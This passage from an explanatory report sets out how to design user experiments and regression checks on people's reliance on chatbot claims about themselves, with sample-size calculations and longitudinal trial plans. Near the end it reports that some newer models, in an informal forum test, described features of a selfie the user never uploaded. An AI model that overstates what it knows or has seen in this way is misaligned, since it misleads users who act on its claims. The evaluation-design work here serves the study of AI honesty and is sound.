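The confident claim should be true in half of the cases and false in the other half, and the researchers need to know which. If the chatbot says "I can't tell", it gives people no answer to follow, so relative AI reliance has no meaning for that group. The researchers must therefore also compare the decisions themselves, by counting how often people in each of the four groups report an innocent pupil or let a chatbot's essay through.

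The record gives people information that a notice doesn't, so anyone who reads it should do better. The experiment would have to find out how many people read it, so the record should stay closed until someone clicks to open it. The researchers should avoid telling participants that the study is about chatbot errors.

Asking participants to write down a decision before the chatbot answers would show whether they would have been better off not consulting it. In Schemmer and colleagues' study, for example, participants who saw no highlighted words were right 55.5% of the time on their own and 53.9% after the advice. But writing down a first decision may make people more careful than usual, so researchers could limit this step to half the participants.

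The participants also matter. In 20 of the 22 experiments in the review, they were laypeople or paid online workers rather than people who made such decisions for a living. Teachers may decide differently because they have had to face pupils they accused. Even with teachers, a small bonus for each correct decision only weakly imitates the stakes in a school.

### How many people and how many weeks

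Ibrahim and colleagues recruited 700 people per group to be able to detect a difference of 0.15 standard deviations on a rating scale. An experiment on decisions needs its own calculation, because it has to detect a change in the gap between following right and wrong claims. For an 80% chance of detecting a change of size Δ, each group needs about

*n* = 7.85 × [the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over the four rates] / Δ²

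decisions about true claims, and the same number about false ones. The four rates are those for right and wrong answers, with and without the measure. Measure B widens the gap by 19 points, which gives *n* = 7.85 × 0.81/0.19² ≈ 175. If each person makes one decision, that is 350 people per group, or 1,400 in all.

Testing a weaker measure takes far more people. If the measure lowers the share of wrong claims that people follow from 60% to 50%, and they still follow 80% of right ones, the experiment needs about 5,100 participants. Correcting for comparing three measures with the control group adds about a third, and testing each kind of claim separately triples the total. The experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* had 309 participants on average. With that many people split among four groups and making one decision each, an experiment could reliably detect only a change of about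 40 percentage points in the gap between how often people follow right and wrong claims.

Researchers can save money by having each person make several decisions. Eight decisions with a correlation of 0.2 between them provide about as much information as 3.3 independent ones, which would reduce the number of people needed from 5,100 to about 1,500. But someone who catches the chatbot making an error on the second decision may treat the remaining six differently, so researchers should vary the order and report the first decision separately.

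None of this shows whether a measure still works after a month. According to the review, researchers have rarely studied how reliance develops over time. A longer trial could have people use the chatbot for their own work for four weeks, with the notice always on screen. In the first and last weeks, they would make a decision involving a claim the chatbot makes about what it knows about itself. A second group would see the notice for the first time in week four. If the second group does better that week, the notice has probably become less effective for the first group. If both groups do equally well, it hasn't.

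The researchers would have to plant those decisions because they rarely come up on their own. If 0.4% of conversations include a question about the chatbot itself, a person who starts five conversations a day would ask one only about once in seven weeks. A company could run the trial on its own product and count how many people open a record, but it can't observe what the teacher then says to her pupil.

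### Checking again after each update

A new model can lack an ability that an older one had. *Small public-safe eval pack for live-info honesty, nonexistent uploads, and impossible dates*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes an informal test of six models. In one check, the user asked about the features of a selfie they had never uploaded. GPT-4o and its smaller version passed, while the newer GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 families failed. All six models passed a similar check about a missing spreadsheet, so a developer who tested only with spreadsheets would have missed the failures.

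An overall score can hide such a loss. If six of the 596 prompts in Model Spec Evals concerned self-knowledge and a new model failed all six, its total would fall by about one percentage point. Guo and Wolfe report a bigger drop, from 89% for GPT-5 Thinking to 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, that could be unrelated to self-knowledge. The developer should therefore set separate limits on overstatement and over-denial for each kind of claim, and hold back an update that exceeds any of them. To have a good chance of noticing that overstatements have risen from 5% to 10% of replies, the developer needs about 430 independent replies from each version.

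Developers should run the same check when the product changes, even if the model doesn't. A new search tool can turn correct replies into over-denials, so the answer key has to be updated before the test is run, or outdated replies will be marked correct. Developers should also keep some questions unchanged from one version to the next so that scores remain comparable, and keep all test questions out of the training data.

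The experiment with users is too expensive to repeat for every update, but it is worth repeating when the wording of a notice or reply changes, or when the chatbot's accuracy rises or falls sharply. If a chatbot's answers go from 20% right to 90% right, an unchanged notice like Measure A goes from preventing mistakes to causing them.
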